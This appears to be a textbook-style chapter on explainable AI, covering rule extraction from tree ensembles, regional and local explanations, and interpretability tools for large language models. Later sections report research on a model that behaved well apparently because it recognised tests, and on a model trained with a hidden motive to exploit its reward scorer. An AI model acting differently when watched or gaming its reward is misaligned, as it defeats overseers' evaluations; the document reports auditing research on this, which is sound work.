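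Rare groups need a separate check, because most of these methods favour common cases. In the two-tree forest, our applicant was the third prototype when all profiles were equally common. If only 1% of applicants had this profile and the other seven profiles remained equally common, it would be the last of five prototypes, and an analyst who stopped at four would miss it. Tan and colleagues have a version that gives more weight to small classes, but that version wouldn't help here, because our applicant is a rare case in the large class of refusals. The analyst should look at the cases furthest from any prototype.

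Finally, a discovery needs a follow-up test suited to the claim. Testing a claim about the model means changing the input and running the model again, as Lapuschkin's team did with the source tag, while a claim about the world needs new cases or an experiment. If the telecom company thinks a group of customers is leaving because of price, it can offer a discount to a randomly chosen half of them and see whether fewer leave than in the other half.

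Follow-up studies have confirmed some discoveries made by clustering. In 2000, researchers who clustered breast tumours by gene activity found several subtypes. In 2003, a study found the same main subtypes in other teams' data on different patients. Allen and colleagues write that the discovery led to new ways of diagnosing and treating the disease based on a patient's subtype.

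## Methods that serve several objectives at once

If a bank uses separate methods to produce its overview and its refusal letters, the two may contradict each other. *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations* (2020) raises this problem for earlier work that used one simplified model for the overview and another for single cases. A hybrid method avoids it by deriving both from the same source. It can extract rules from a forest, combine many local explanations, or divide the inputs into regions and explain each region. Extracted rules and regions can reproduce the loan model exactly, but combining local explanations can lose information even on that model. On larger models, all three approaches lose some information.

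### Rules taken from a forest

Every route from the top of a decision tree to an endpoint is an if-then rule, so a forest already contains thousands of rules. The hard part is choosing a few of them. Deng (2014), in *Interpreting Tree Ensembles with inTrees*, does this in five steps:

1. Collect the conditions along each route, down to a chosen depth.
2. Give each set of conditions an outcome, the most common class among all the training cases that meet them.
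3. Measure each rule's frequency (the share of cases that meet its conditions), its error (the share of those cases with a different class) and its length.
4. Remove conditions that make little difference to the error.
5. Select a small set of rules that don't duplicate one another.

The fourth step uses the relative increase in error:

increase = (error without the condition − error with it) / error with it

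If dropping a condition raises a rule's error from 0.100 to 0.104, the increase is 4%. With a threshold of 5%, the condition goes. (If the error is zero, a tiny number replaces it in the denominator.)

One route through a tree for the loan model might be "if debt is low, income is high and history is long, approve". Either of the last two conditions can be removed without causing any errors, but not both. Removing history first leaves "low debt and high income", while removing income first leaves "low debt and long history". Deng doesn't optimise the order of removal, so which condition stays in the rule can be a matter of chance.

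Deng tested the method on 100 simulated games in which a team of ten, drawn from 20 players, won if it included exactly one of players 1 and 2. A forest of 100 trees contained 1,835 different sets of conditions. One rule predicted a loss if players 1, 2 and 19 were all absent. It covered 7% of games and made no errors. Pruning removed the irrelevant player 19 from the rule, which raised its coverage to 22% without introducing errors. The final set had four rules, one for each combination of players 1 and 2.

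In the second step, Deng takes the outcomes from the training data because each tree has seen only part of it. The resulting rules therefore describe the data and can disagree with the forest, so an auditor of the forest should use its own predictions as the outcomes instead. Deng also compared the extracted rule lists with a single decision tree on 20 standard data sets. The rule lists did better on 13 and worse on five, but the comparison measured errors in predicting real outcomes, not fidelity to the forest.

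*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) replaces a random forest with a short list of rules. It allows each test to split a feature only at one of its deciles, so the identical rule can appear in many trees. It then keeps the rules that appear in more than a chosen share of the trees, drops any that more frequent rules make redundant, and averages the rest. SIRUS typically grows about ten times as many trees as an ordinary forest, because the list of rules needs more trees to stabilize than the predictions do.

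SIRUS produced seven rules from records of 887 Titanic passengers. One gives a survival rate of 95% for women in first or second class and 25% for everyone else. This rule is a good overview and also describes a type of survivor. It works less well as a local explanation, because the prediction for each passenger is the average of all seven rules. For a woman in first class who paid at least £10.50 and had no parents or children aboard, the 95% rule is the most striking reason for the prediction, but averaging it with the other six lowers the prediction to 64%.

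The main advantage of SIRUS is stability. The table compares SIRUS with a single tree and with two earlier methods that add up weighted rules from an ensemble of trees, using data on 1,000 German credit applicants. Stability is the average share of rules that two models have in common when each is trained on a different nine tenths of the data. The error is 1 minus the AUC.

| Method | Rules | Stability | Error |
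|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree (CART) | 18 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| RuleFit | 33 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Node harvest | 33 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| SIRUS | 20 | 0.66 | 0.25 |

The full forest had an error of 0.20, so the bank would give up some accuracy to get a readable list. Someone who repeated the RuleFit analysis on slightly different data would lose about three quarters of the rules, and with them most of the "types of borrower" in the first report. SIRUS keeps about two thirds of its rules. Bénard and colleagues stop at 25 rules because they consider a longer list unreadable, although they call the number arbitrary.

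### When hundreds of rules overlap

The loan model's two approval rules can serve as overview, reason and pattern because a reader can check both at a glance. In a forest of 500 trees, each applicant reaches one endpoint in every tree, so 500 rules apply to each applicant, and many of them give conflicting predictions. *Making Tree Ensembles Interpretable* (2016) describes how to turn these into rules that don't overlap, by intersecting the regions covered by one endpoint from each tree. But even two trees with 64 endpoints each can produce up to 4,096 such intersections.

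A much shorter list of rules can be nearly as accurate. Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko (2025), in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles*, predicted household income from a survey of 4,000 Americans. An ensemble of 500 trees, which takes 32,000 rules to write out, accounted for 55% of the variation in income. Ten rules extracted from it accounted for 50%, while a single small tree accounted for 28%.

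Their method shortens the rules as well as the list. The analyst sets a limit on total size, where each rule counts as either one unit or one unit per condition. Counting conditions favours short rules but still allows a long one where it is needed to capture an interaction. Liu and colleagues recommend trying a range of limits. On a set of wind measurements, accuracy rose sharply up to 16 rules and hardly at all after that.

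The ten income rules could be a good overview, but they were fitted to actual incomes. A bank that wanted to use them to explain the original 500 trees would still have to measure their fidelity to the trees' predictions and check whether the lost accuracy fell mostly on one group.

The best rules for an overview may be the wrong ones for a single case. *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) generates rules in the same way for both purposes but selects them differently. Its example predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The global rule applies to people aged between 28 and 60 who have capital gains above about $7,000 and work no more than 89.5 hours a week. The local rule for the same outcome applies to a husband or wife with some college education who has one of five kinds of occupation and works more than 30.5 hours a week. The rules share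 only one feature, working hours, for which the global rule sets a maximum and the local rule a minimum. The global rule might not explain an individual's prediction, for example if that person has no capital gains.

### Averaging the explanations of single cases

Another approach starts with the local explanations, which can be accurate even when no short overview is. The simplest way to combine them is to average each feature's absolute Shapley values over all applicants. If the signs were kept, the loan model's positive and negative values would cancel and every average would be zero.

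importance of a feature = average of |its Shapley value| over all cases

The loan model's averages are 0.375 for debt, 0.125 for income and 0.125 for history, the same as the permutation importances. They also don't show that a high income and a long history can replace each other. All three averages are the same for the second bank, where neither can replace the other.

Splitting the averages by group helps a little. Income averages 0.19 among low-debt applicants and 0.06 among high-debt applicants. But the second figure should arguably be zero, since the model refuses everyone with high debt whatever their income. It is above zero because half of the orders in which we reveal the features put income before debt, and a high income makes approval more likely while the debt is still unknown.

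SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with LIME, avoids averaging explanations by showing a few of them in full. It scores each feature by its weight across all the LIME explanations, then repeatedly picks the case whose explanation adds the most total importance from features not yet covered.

SP-LIME picks examples whose explanations together cover the features a model uses, but those examples may not cover every kind of decision the model makes. Suppose we ask for two loan applicants, and LIME uses a neighbourhood so narrow that only changes to a single feature count. SP-LIME could pick one applicant approved for low debt and a high income, and another approved for low debt and a long history. Their explanations cover all three features, but the reader never sees a refusal.

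### Merging local rules

Local rules can be merged into global ones. *Glocal Explanations of Expected Goal Models in Soccer* (2023) describes a method called GLocalX that does this by combining similar local explanations in stages. The result is a hierarchy with detailed rules at the bottom and general ones at the top.

The eight loan profiles need only four local rules, because some share the same sufficient reason:

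- Low debt and high income: approve.
- Low debt and long history: approve.
- High debt: refuse.
- Low income and new account: refuse.

These rules are still exact. The obvious next step is to merge the two approval rules, which share the condition of low debt. But the merged rule, "approve if debt is low", also covers our refused applicant, who still meets the last rule. The set is one rule shorter, but it now gives this applicant two contradictory answers. A merging algorithm can allow this because the other seven of the eight profiles are unaffected, even though the result is unacceptable to the applicant.

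*Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) reports a preliminary test on a random forest in which merging reduced about 600 local rules to about 50, with fidelity comparable to that of the full set. Fifty rules is still twice the SIRUS limit.

*CFIRE* (2025) is stricter about merged rules, which may use only features that the local explanations flag. It finds sets of features that these explanations often flag together and draws the smallest box around the training cases that share such a set. This guards against the problem with the home-ownership surrogate, which matched a bank's decisions using a feature the bank's model ignored. The method depends on the local explanations being right, and different local methods often flag different features.

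Finding patterns does not require merging every local explanation into a complete set. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) find, for each decision, a small set of inputs that is enough to produce it, then cluster similar sets across many cases. Cases that fit no cluster can be left out.

*MELODY* (Chan, Nonato and colleagues, 2020) summarises a model's local explanations while keeping the individual cases available. It puts the explanations in a table, with a row for each case and a column for each feature, and groups similar rows and similar columns at the same time. In a model that recognises 200 bird species, one group shows that the model uses yellowish patches on the upper body to identify species related to the yellowthroat. A user can open the group and then a single photograph, such as one of a yellow-throated vireo that the model misclassified because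 its beak and neck resembled those of a blue-winged warbler.

The summary can still mislead readers who don't check the individual cases behind it. In a small example from Chan and colleagues, one case relies only on the fourth feature. After grouping, it appears to rely on the third feature half as much as on the fourth, because another case in its group uses both.

### Testing a generalisation

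People also generalise from local explanations informally, after reading a few of them. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, turn such generalisations into rules that can be tested. Each rule predicts a range of scores for certain features, and has three measures of quality:

coverage = share of all feature values to which the rule applies

validity = share of those whose score falls in the predicted range

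sharpness = 1 − probability that a randomly chosen score would fall in that range

Our refused applicant's low income has a Shapley value of −0.29, but a low income does not always count this strongly against people. A rule with the range −0.30 to −0.28 is valid for only one of the four low-income profiles. Widening the range to between −0.30 and −0.04 makes the rule valid for all four, but then we learn little more from it than that a low income counts against people to some extent.

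Zhou and colleagues found a much worse case in a model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In one review, the word "memorable" had a SHAP score of 0.48. Words that are even more positive, such as "flawless", scored at least that high only 3.1% of the time. A range that covered about 90% of their scores had to stretch from −0.01 to 1, which allows almost any positive effect and even a slightly negative one.

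They also tested what a reader could learn from 1, 10 or 30 explanations, chosen either at random or by SP-LIME's selection method. Generalisations from a single explanation were unreliable either way. SP-LIME's selection showed readers a wider range of words, but their conclusions were generally less valid than those drawn from random cases, because the selection under-represented common words. Varied examples are useful for finding unusual behaviour but are a poor basis for estimating what is typical.

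Their own nine rules covered every word and were valid for 89.4% of them in new reviews, but the rules' ranges were so wide that they would contain a randomly chosen score about 74% of the time. Writing the rules took about three hours. Unlike 30 separate explanations, the rules give the reader a measure of how imprecise they are.

### Dividing the input space

The loan model is simpler once we split the applicants by debt. A regional explanation, which holds for one part of the input space, can use this split.

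A method called MUSE, which *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes, produces rules at two levels. An outer condition marks out a region, and inner rules describe the model's decisions there:

- If debt is low: approve people with a high income, approve people with a long history, and refuse people with neither.
- If debt is high: refuse.

*Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017) introduced BETA, an earlier method with the same two levels. The paper points out that a reader needs to read only the outer condition and one inner rule. This is an advantage over a list in which each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. For example, if the first rule in such a list covers high debt and the second is "otherwise, if income is high, approve", someone who read only the second would think a high income was enough and miss that debt must also be low.

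Inner rules can still overlap on larger models. If two apply to the same case, BETA uses the one that agrees with the model more often. The other rule may look just as relevant to the person concerned, so a local explanation taken from BETA should name the rule BETA used.

MUSE can also miss rare cases. According to *How do I fool you?*, it draws its candidate conditions from combinations that occur frequently in the data, then looks for a set that is both readable and faithful to the model. If only one applicant in a thousand had our applicant's profile, the condition describing them might never become a candidate. The same paper adapts MUSE to build deliberately misleading explanations, so neat regions don't guarantee that an explanation is trustworthy.

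### An experiment with house prices

In *Incremental XAI*, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) compared regional explanations with global and local ones in an experiment with 160 people recruited online. The model was a random forest trained on house sales in King County, Washington. Each explanation was a weighted sum of a house's number of bathrooms, living area, quality grade and age.

The global version used the same weights for every house. The regional version had one set of weights for houses under 2,500 square feet and another for larger ones. The incremental version gave the weights for smaller houses and then listed what to add for larger ones, with as many of the additions as possible set to zero. For example, 1,000 square feet of living area added $95,000 to the price of a smaller house and $120,000 more than that to the price of a larger one. The local version used LIME to fit separate weights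 for each house.

The table shows how far each explanation's own estimate was from the model's price, on average.

| Explanation | Smaller houses | Larger houses |
|---|---|---|
| Global | $54,300 | $107,000 |
| Regional | $35,100 | $85,100 |
| Incremental | $41,300 | $87,700 |
| Local | $26,900 | $47,000 |

Each participant saw one kind of explanation for 30 houses, drawn from a pool in which half were large. For each house, they first guessed what price the model would predict without seeing the weights, then guessed again after seeing the explanation, and finally saw the model's prediction. The first guess tested whether they could apply anything they had learned from earlier houses.

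When they could not see the explanation, people in the global group were off by an average of $270,100, compared with $172,600 for the other three groups combined. When they could see it, the average error was $145,100 in the global group and $66,000 in the others. The average house price was $589,800.

The global explanation was less accurate, but that explains only part of the difference. For an equal mix of small and large houses, its own error would be about $81,000, against an average of about $54,000 for the other three. That gap of $27,000 is much smaller than the $79,000 gap between the participants who could see the explanations. People in the global group would have done much better by copying the explanation's estimate. In an earlier study with 14 students, some found it unrealistic that a bathroom should add the same amount to the price of every house. Participants in the main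 experiment may have thought the same and adjusted the estimate by guesswork.

Bo and colleagues expected the group given local explanations to be the worst at guessing without help, but across all houses it did about as well as the regional and incremental groups. It fell behind on the larger, less typical houses. A local explanation gives the reader new weights each time without showing where they stop applying, while the other two versions state a boundary.

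The size of that disadvantage is uncertain. Bo and colleagues give $104,600 both as the average error of the regional and incremental groups on larger houses and as the amount by which those groups did better. Only the second reading fits the accompanying 17.7%, which is a share of the average house price. They also describe the comparison group once as the local group and once as the local and global groups together. It would be best to check the figure with them before quoting it.

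The incremental version's advantage over the regional one was mostly speed. People in the incremental and global groups took about 47 seconds per guess, and those in the regional and local groups took about 56. The incremental version didn't help people predict prices any better, and they remembered its constant term slightly but not significantly better. Ratings of helpfulness didn't differ significantly between any of the four groups, so a satisfaction survey wouldn't have revealed the weakness of the global version.

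Every group received an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether the global version was better than none. Everyone also learned from seeing the model's price after each house. The regional explanations had only one boundary, and a model that needed 20 regions would again produce a list too long to remember.

### Local and global scores on the same scale

Inputs such as pixels mean nothing when averaged over many pictures, so *Best of both worlds* (Schrouff, Baur and colleagues, 2021) explains image classifiers with concepts such as stripes. The method uses example pictures to find the direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a concept, then measures how much of the change in the prediction between a neutral starting image and the actual picture lies along that direction. The score for one picture is a local explanation, and the average over a class of pictures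 is a global one. Because both are on the same scale, a user can see whether stripes mattered more for one picture than they do on average for its class.

The method also corrected a fault in an earlier global method, TCAV, which averages the direction of each effect but ignores its size. In one test, a network classified bars as horizontal or vertical, and their colour was irrelevant. TCAV still rated colour as significant in two of the network's three layers, but the new scores didn't.

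In a user study, Schrouff and colleagues found that their combined explanations were more useful than global explanations alone or no explanation. By contrast, Radensky and colleagues found no reliable benefit from having both local and global explanations in a research-paper recommender. One possible reason is that the recommender's two explanations were separate lists of terms, which users had to connect themselves.

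The drawback of this approach is that somebody has to choose the concepts and collect examples of them. If a classifier relied on a source tag in the corner of its photographs, the method would not reveal this unless somebody had included source tags among the concepts.

### Asking questions of an overview

People may be able to search an overview that is too long to read. *GLARE* (Vasu and Mangannavar, 2026) stores the local explanations of an image classifier in a database and lets users ask about them in ordinary language. The classifier sorts photographs into scenes such as bedrooms and kitchens, and each explanation lists objects that were enough for the classifier to reach its decision. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, and the user gets a short answer, statistics and a few example pictures.

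The main version returned the right result for 95.2% of 500 new questions of the 24 types it was trained on, compared with 74.4% for a simple program that looked for set phrases. The main version's accuracy fell to 35.0% on 300 questions whose wording or type was unfamiliar. Vasu and Mangannavar used fairly small language models, and a current one might well do better.

The wrong answers are hard to spot because over 99% of the unfamiliar questions still produced a query that ran. The language model tended to fall back on the closest familiar type of question. Vasu and Mangannavar call this graceful degradation, but for an auditor, an error message would be safer than a correct answer to a different question. The interface should at least show the question it answered.

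The wording of an answer can also change its meaning. When asked which objects appear with sculptures in living rooms, GLARE answered that sculptures most often appear with walls (80% of the time) and sofas (60%). The figures come from 15 pictures and count only objects that the explanations marked as important, so they describe what the classifier relied on, but the answer reads like a fact about living rooms. Vasu and Mangannavar tested only whether the results were right, so their tests don't show whether users would notice the difference.

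People using a searchable overview also have to know what to search for. An auditor who suspects that the classifier uses snow to recognise wolves can check this in seconds, but the doctors who found the asthma rule hadn't been looking for it, so they needed something they could read from beginning to end.

### When to keep explanations separate

One hybrid explanation is enough if it is short and matches the model on every case that matters, as the two loan rules do. It can also be enough if the reader needs it for only one purpose.

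Otherwise the bank should test the hybrid in each role. If its reason for a particular refusal fails the usual checks on a local explanation, the applicant needs a separate explanation. A hybrid with 95% fidelity would disagree with the bank's model about one applicant in 20, so it couldn't explain the model's decisions in those cases, and those applicants may well be the ones who complain.

Separate explanations are also better when shortening would remove what someone is looking for. A summary that leaves out a group making up 1% of customers is fine for a manager, but a researcher looking for new types of customer needs to see that group. The researcher should work from the full set of local explanations, before any merging.

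The bank then has to keep the explanations from seeming to contradict each other. Our applicant's letter does this by stating which reasons apply only to that applicant. The bank should also produce the overview and the letters from the same version of the model, since retraining could make either one out of date.

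## The same objectives in large neural networks

The inputs to a tabular model have names, such as income or debt. A large language model such as Claude or Gemini instead takes text, which software splits into words and word fragments called tokens, and produces one new token at a time. Ranking tokens by importance would not give a useful overview, because the effect of a word depends on the words around it. To explain these models, researchers first have to find something inside them to list.

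### Splitting a model's activity into parts

For every token, each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. A single activation rarely has a clear meaning. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: Texas, cooking and music. It can give each concept its own direction in a plane, say (1, 0) for Texas, (−0.5, 0.87) for cooking and (−0.5, −0.87) for music. The first neuron then responds to all three. But if a text is about Texas with a strength of 2, the activations are (2, 0), and their dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. Setting negative scores to zero leaves only Texas, at the right strength. If the text is about Texas and cooking, both with a strength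 of 2, the scores are 1, 1 and −2. These scores identify the right concepts but at half their actual strengths, so the method works best when few concepts are active at once.

A sparse autoencoder learns such directions from examples, without anybody having to name the concepts first:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text and record one layer's activations, h, at each token.
2. Multiply h by a table of learned weights, add learned constants and set negative results to zero. The new list, z, is much longer than h, but most of its entries are zero.
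3. Multiply each entry of z by its own learned direction and add up the results to get a copy of the activations, ĥ.
4. Adjust the weights and directions so that the copy is accurate and few entries are active.
5. For each entry, read the texts on which it was most active and write a label.

*Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025), which uses the method to look for recurring steps in models' reasoning, gives the quantity that training minimises:

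squared distance between ĥ and h + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

A larger λ gives a shorter description of each token and a less accurate copy. Most researchers call the entries of z "features", but some call them "latents", which avoids confusion with input features such as income.

### An inventory too long to read

The full set of labelled latents is a kind of global overview, an inventory of what the model can represent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, built one for Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model, by training autoencoders with up to 34 million latents on a single layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used 30 million latents across all the layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an average of 235 active at each token.

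A person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 280 years to read 34 million labels at one minute each. The penalty in the formula keeps each token's description short, but nothing limits the size of the dictionary.

People can't write labels for millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes software in which language models write the labels and score them. The score usually measures how well a label predicts when the latent will be active. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) warns that a label with a good score may fail on different data.

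Labels can also mislead because they are based on the examples that activate a latent most strongly. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet became famous as the "Golden Gate Bridge feature", but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that most of the text that activates it is unrelated to the bridge.

A larger dictionary can make an overview harder to build. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them, but found none. Each latent covered only some of the contexts, and latents became more specific as the dictionary grew. A reader who wants to know when the model outputs "during" has to find all the relevant latents and combine them.

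### Tracing one answer

Ameisen and colleagues also introduced attribution graphs, which are local explanations. Each one traces how a model got from a particular prompt to its next token.

1. Train a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a block of neurons will output. Its latents can then replace those neurons.
2. Run the model on one prompt. Fix its attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add an error term wherever the replacement differs from the model. On this prompt, the two now give identical outputs.
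3. Draw arrows between the active latents. The arrows into a latent add up to the total input it receives.
4. Remove the latents and arrows that contribute least to the output.
5. Group latents that play similar roles, then test the story by suppressing a group in the original model.

The strength of each arrow is

arrow = activation of the source latent × weight from source to target

The error terms in the second step matter a great deal. Without them, the best replacement for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original model on only half of the test prompts, though Ameisen and colleagues had excluded easy prompts from the test.

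Shortening a graph loses information, just as shortening a set of rules does. The table shows one graph for a prompt about an acronym, cut to four sizes. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important latents comes from parts still in the graph.

| Latents and other items kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 27 items are too many to consider together, so researchers group them. The groups work as cognitive chunks and, like other chunks, hide the individual items in them.

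The best-known example is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have worked out that the state is Texas or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph showed both. One route ran from latents for Dallas to latents for Texas, which combined with latents for "capital" to promote "Austin". A second route ran directly from Dallas to Austin.

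Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the Dallas latents, which weakened the Texas latents and led the model to name other state capitals. When they suppressed the latents for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a prompt about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the Texas step affects the answer, because a purely memorised link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have produced Sacramento.

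They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

### Why the graphs don't add up to the whole model

One obstacle is that the graphs leave out how the model computes its attention patterns. Asked when the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers B. The graph shows that a latent marked option B as correct, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

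Error terms can also hide the cause of a model's behavior. When someone disguised a request for password-stealing software with scrambled capital letters, the model refused it. But the graph represented the scrambled words almost entirely as error, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

Graphs also show only active latents, although inactive ones can matter just as much. Claude 3.5 Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model confidently invents an answer, a researcher has to know that these latents should have been active.

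A more direct route to an overview is to skip the prompts and read the weights between latents. But 30 million latents form about 450 trillion pairs, and many pairs have a large weight even though the two latents are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this:

corrected weight = raw weight × average of (source activation × target activation) / average target activation

The corrected weight between two latents is zero if they never occur together, even if that is because one always switches the other off. The correction can therefore remove the connections that matter most for refusals and invented answers.

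The weights were much easier to read within one narrow subject. For sums of two numbers below 100, most connections made sense. For example, some latents detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9, and fed into latents for answers ending in 5. Other latents estimated the size of the answer. This is a regional explanation because it covers one kind of prompt, and it still needed 2,931 latents in the smaller model.

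*Circuit-Diff* (2026) covers a still smaller region, one fact in several wordings. It scores how far each latent moves in each wording, discards latents that move in different directions, and combines the scores in two ways:

combined score = (average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1/2 or ρ = 2

Suppose one latent scores 1 in each of four wordings, while another scores 4 in one wording and 0 in the rest. With ρ = 1/2, their combined scores are 1 and 0.25, so the latent that recurs ranks higher. With ρ = 2, the scores are 1 and 2, so the latent with a single strong effect ranks higher. The discarded latents are also worth checking, because an effect that reverses with the wording is an interaction, and an overview that omits it could be wrong about both wordings.

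### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Sparse autoencoders have done badly at some tasks that researchers hoped they would do well. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that these tasks were mostly poorly suited to the method. If a researcher already has a concept in mind, such as rudeness, they can collect examples and train a detector directly. An autoencoder is more useful when the researcher is looking for an unknown concept, such as an unsuspected cue that biases a model's decisions.

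HypotheSAEs, which Rajiv Movva and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies this to collections of text. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes how the method works. Suppose a news site wants to know what makes people click on headlines. An autoencoder first turns each headline into a short list of active latents. A statistical model then selects the few latents that best predict clicks. For each of these, a language model compares headlines that activate it strongly with headlines that don't activate it, and writes the difference as a hypothesis, such as "mentions being surprised". On real data sets, Movva and colleagues found about twice as many statistically significant hypotheses as with earlier methods, using far less computation.

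These hypotheses are about headlines and readers, but finding patterns in a model's behaviour requires the model's outputs. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares the answers of different chat models. It found, for example, that Grok-4 asks users for more context more often than GPT-5 does (a gap of 45.6 points) and that GPT-OSS-120B uses tables more than a Qwen model does (a gap of 38.1 points). Someone comparing the models could have missed both differences, because neither concerns whether an answer is right.

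Peng and colleagues' distinction fits the experience of Google DeepMind's interpretability team. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team reports that it had expected detectors built from sparse latents to hold up better on unfamiliar data but found this largely false. The team still considers autoencoders powerful for discovering things nobody was looking for.

An autoencoder can reveal only what its dictionary contains. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to investigate a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a hidden motive. Its developers had trained it to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scored its answers, for example by putting chocolate in recipes. An autoencoder trained on general text revealed individual habits, including the chocolate,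 but not the motive behind them, and it didn't reliably help the agents. In earlier work, agents had succeeded with an autoencoder trained on the same documents as the model, but an auditor usually can't know which documents to include. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) proposes specialised autoencoders for rare concepts, but somebody still has to choose which subjects they specialise in.

### Full accounts or practical results

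Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete account of a model. Lindsey and colleagues want to reverse-engineer language models. They argue that simple tools can often test a hypothesis, but that thinking of the right one is the hard part and will get harder as models improve. Methods that assume little can reveal mechanisms nobody would have guessed.

The Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal in 2025. It had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately autoencoders copy activations, but couldn't say how useful a smaller error was. It now judges methods by proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for real safety problems.

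*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) uses an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to argue for practical goals over a complete understanding. The model had stopped misbehaving in Anthropic's tests, apparently because it had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for "this is a test" from its activations, misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They found the direction with a simple method, and autoencoders did no better.

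*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that such contests select the wrong methods. Methods that look inside a model have to compete with methods that need fewer resources because they only read its outputs. The methods that survive are therefore the ones that win contests, and they may not have produced any understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post added that nobody could have justified Newton's or Darwin's work by predicting its uses. The team accepts that part of the field should follow its curiosity. It also points out that a proxy task can test understanding directly, for example by asking researchers to find a goal hidden in a model.

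The two sides have partly different objectives. Fixing a known fault may need only a local explanation or a single direction, and a practical test can show whether the fix worked. Approving a model for release requires some assurance about behaviour that nobody has thought to test. A practical test can't show that a method has missed nothing. A full account of the model might, but none exists. Lindsey and colleagues say that finding no problem in a model with their methods would be only weak evidence that it was safe.

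### When language models do the reading

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that the outputs of autoencoders and attribution graphs are themselves complex. Several projects in 2026 used language models to read and summarise these outputs.

Grouping the latents in one attribution graph can take a researcher one or two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had GPT-5 mini do this for about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for a large one. They tested it on graphs of Gemma 2, a small Google model, answering 100 questions like the one about Dallas. GPT-5 mini found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 cases. Amplifying that group made Gemma 2 more likely to give the right answer, and suppressing the group made the right answer less likely.

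They also compared GPT-5 mini's groups with those people had made for 15 graphs. They gave a language model a description of a group and ten latents, and asked it which latent belonged to the group. The model was right 81% to 83% of the time for automatic groups of about the same size as the human ones, and 67% of the time for the human groups. This is encouraging, but language models both wrote the descriptions and chose the latents, so it doesn't show that people would find the automatic groups easier to use. The automatic labels were also too coarse to capture the known mechanism for arithmetic.

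*ADAG* (2026) automates more of the process. It sorts the parts of the graphs for a set of capital-city questions into 64 groups and describes what activates each group and what the group does. A person could read all 64 descriptions in an afternoon, but they cover only one kind of question.

To look for surprises, Patel and colleagues also made graphs for 1,000 snippets from Wikipedia. They had GPT-5.4 choose the ten most interesting and found two worth reporting. One was for a snippet about a highway that "begins to follow the North", where latents for rivers were active although the snippet contained no mention of water. The model then wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", which suggests that it had planned ahead. Using GPT-5.4 made the search possible, since annotating 1,000 graphs by hand would take at least 1,000 hours. But people read only the ten chosen graphs, so nobody knows how many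 interesting ones GPT-5.4 rejected. Reading a random sample of the rejected graphs would give an estimate.

### Descriptions in ordinary English

A natural language autoencoder does without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in a few paragraphs, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The two are rewarded for accurate reconstruction:

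variance explained = 1 − (reconstruction error) / (error from always guessing the average activation)

Their autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8 on this measure. A description can score well without being true, or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, they first trained the copies on summaries of text and then limited how far the writing could drift.

The descriptions have been useful in practice. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model switched languages, as if the model had concluded that the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, faulty training examples that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. When agents investigated the model with a hidden motive, those with these descriptions found the motive even without access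 to the model's training data.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading for themes and trusting claims more if they recur at several tokens. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training, even as reconstruction improved.

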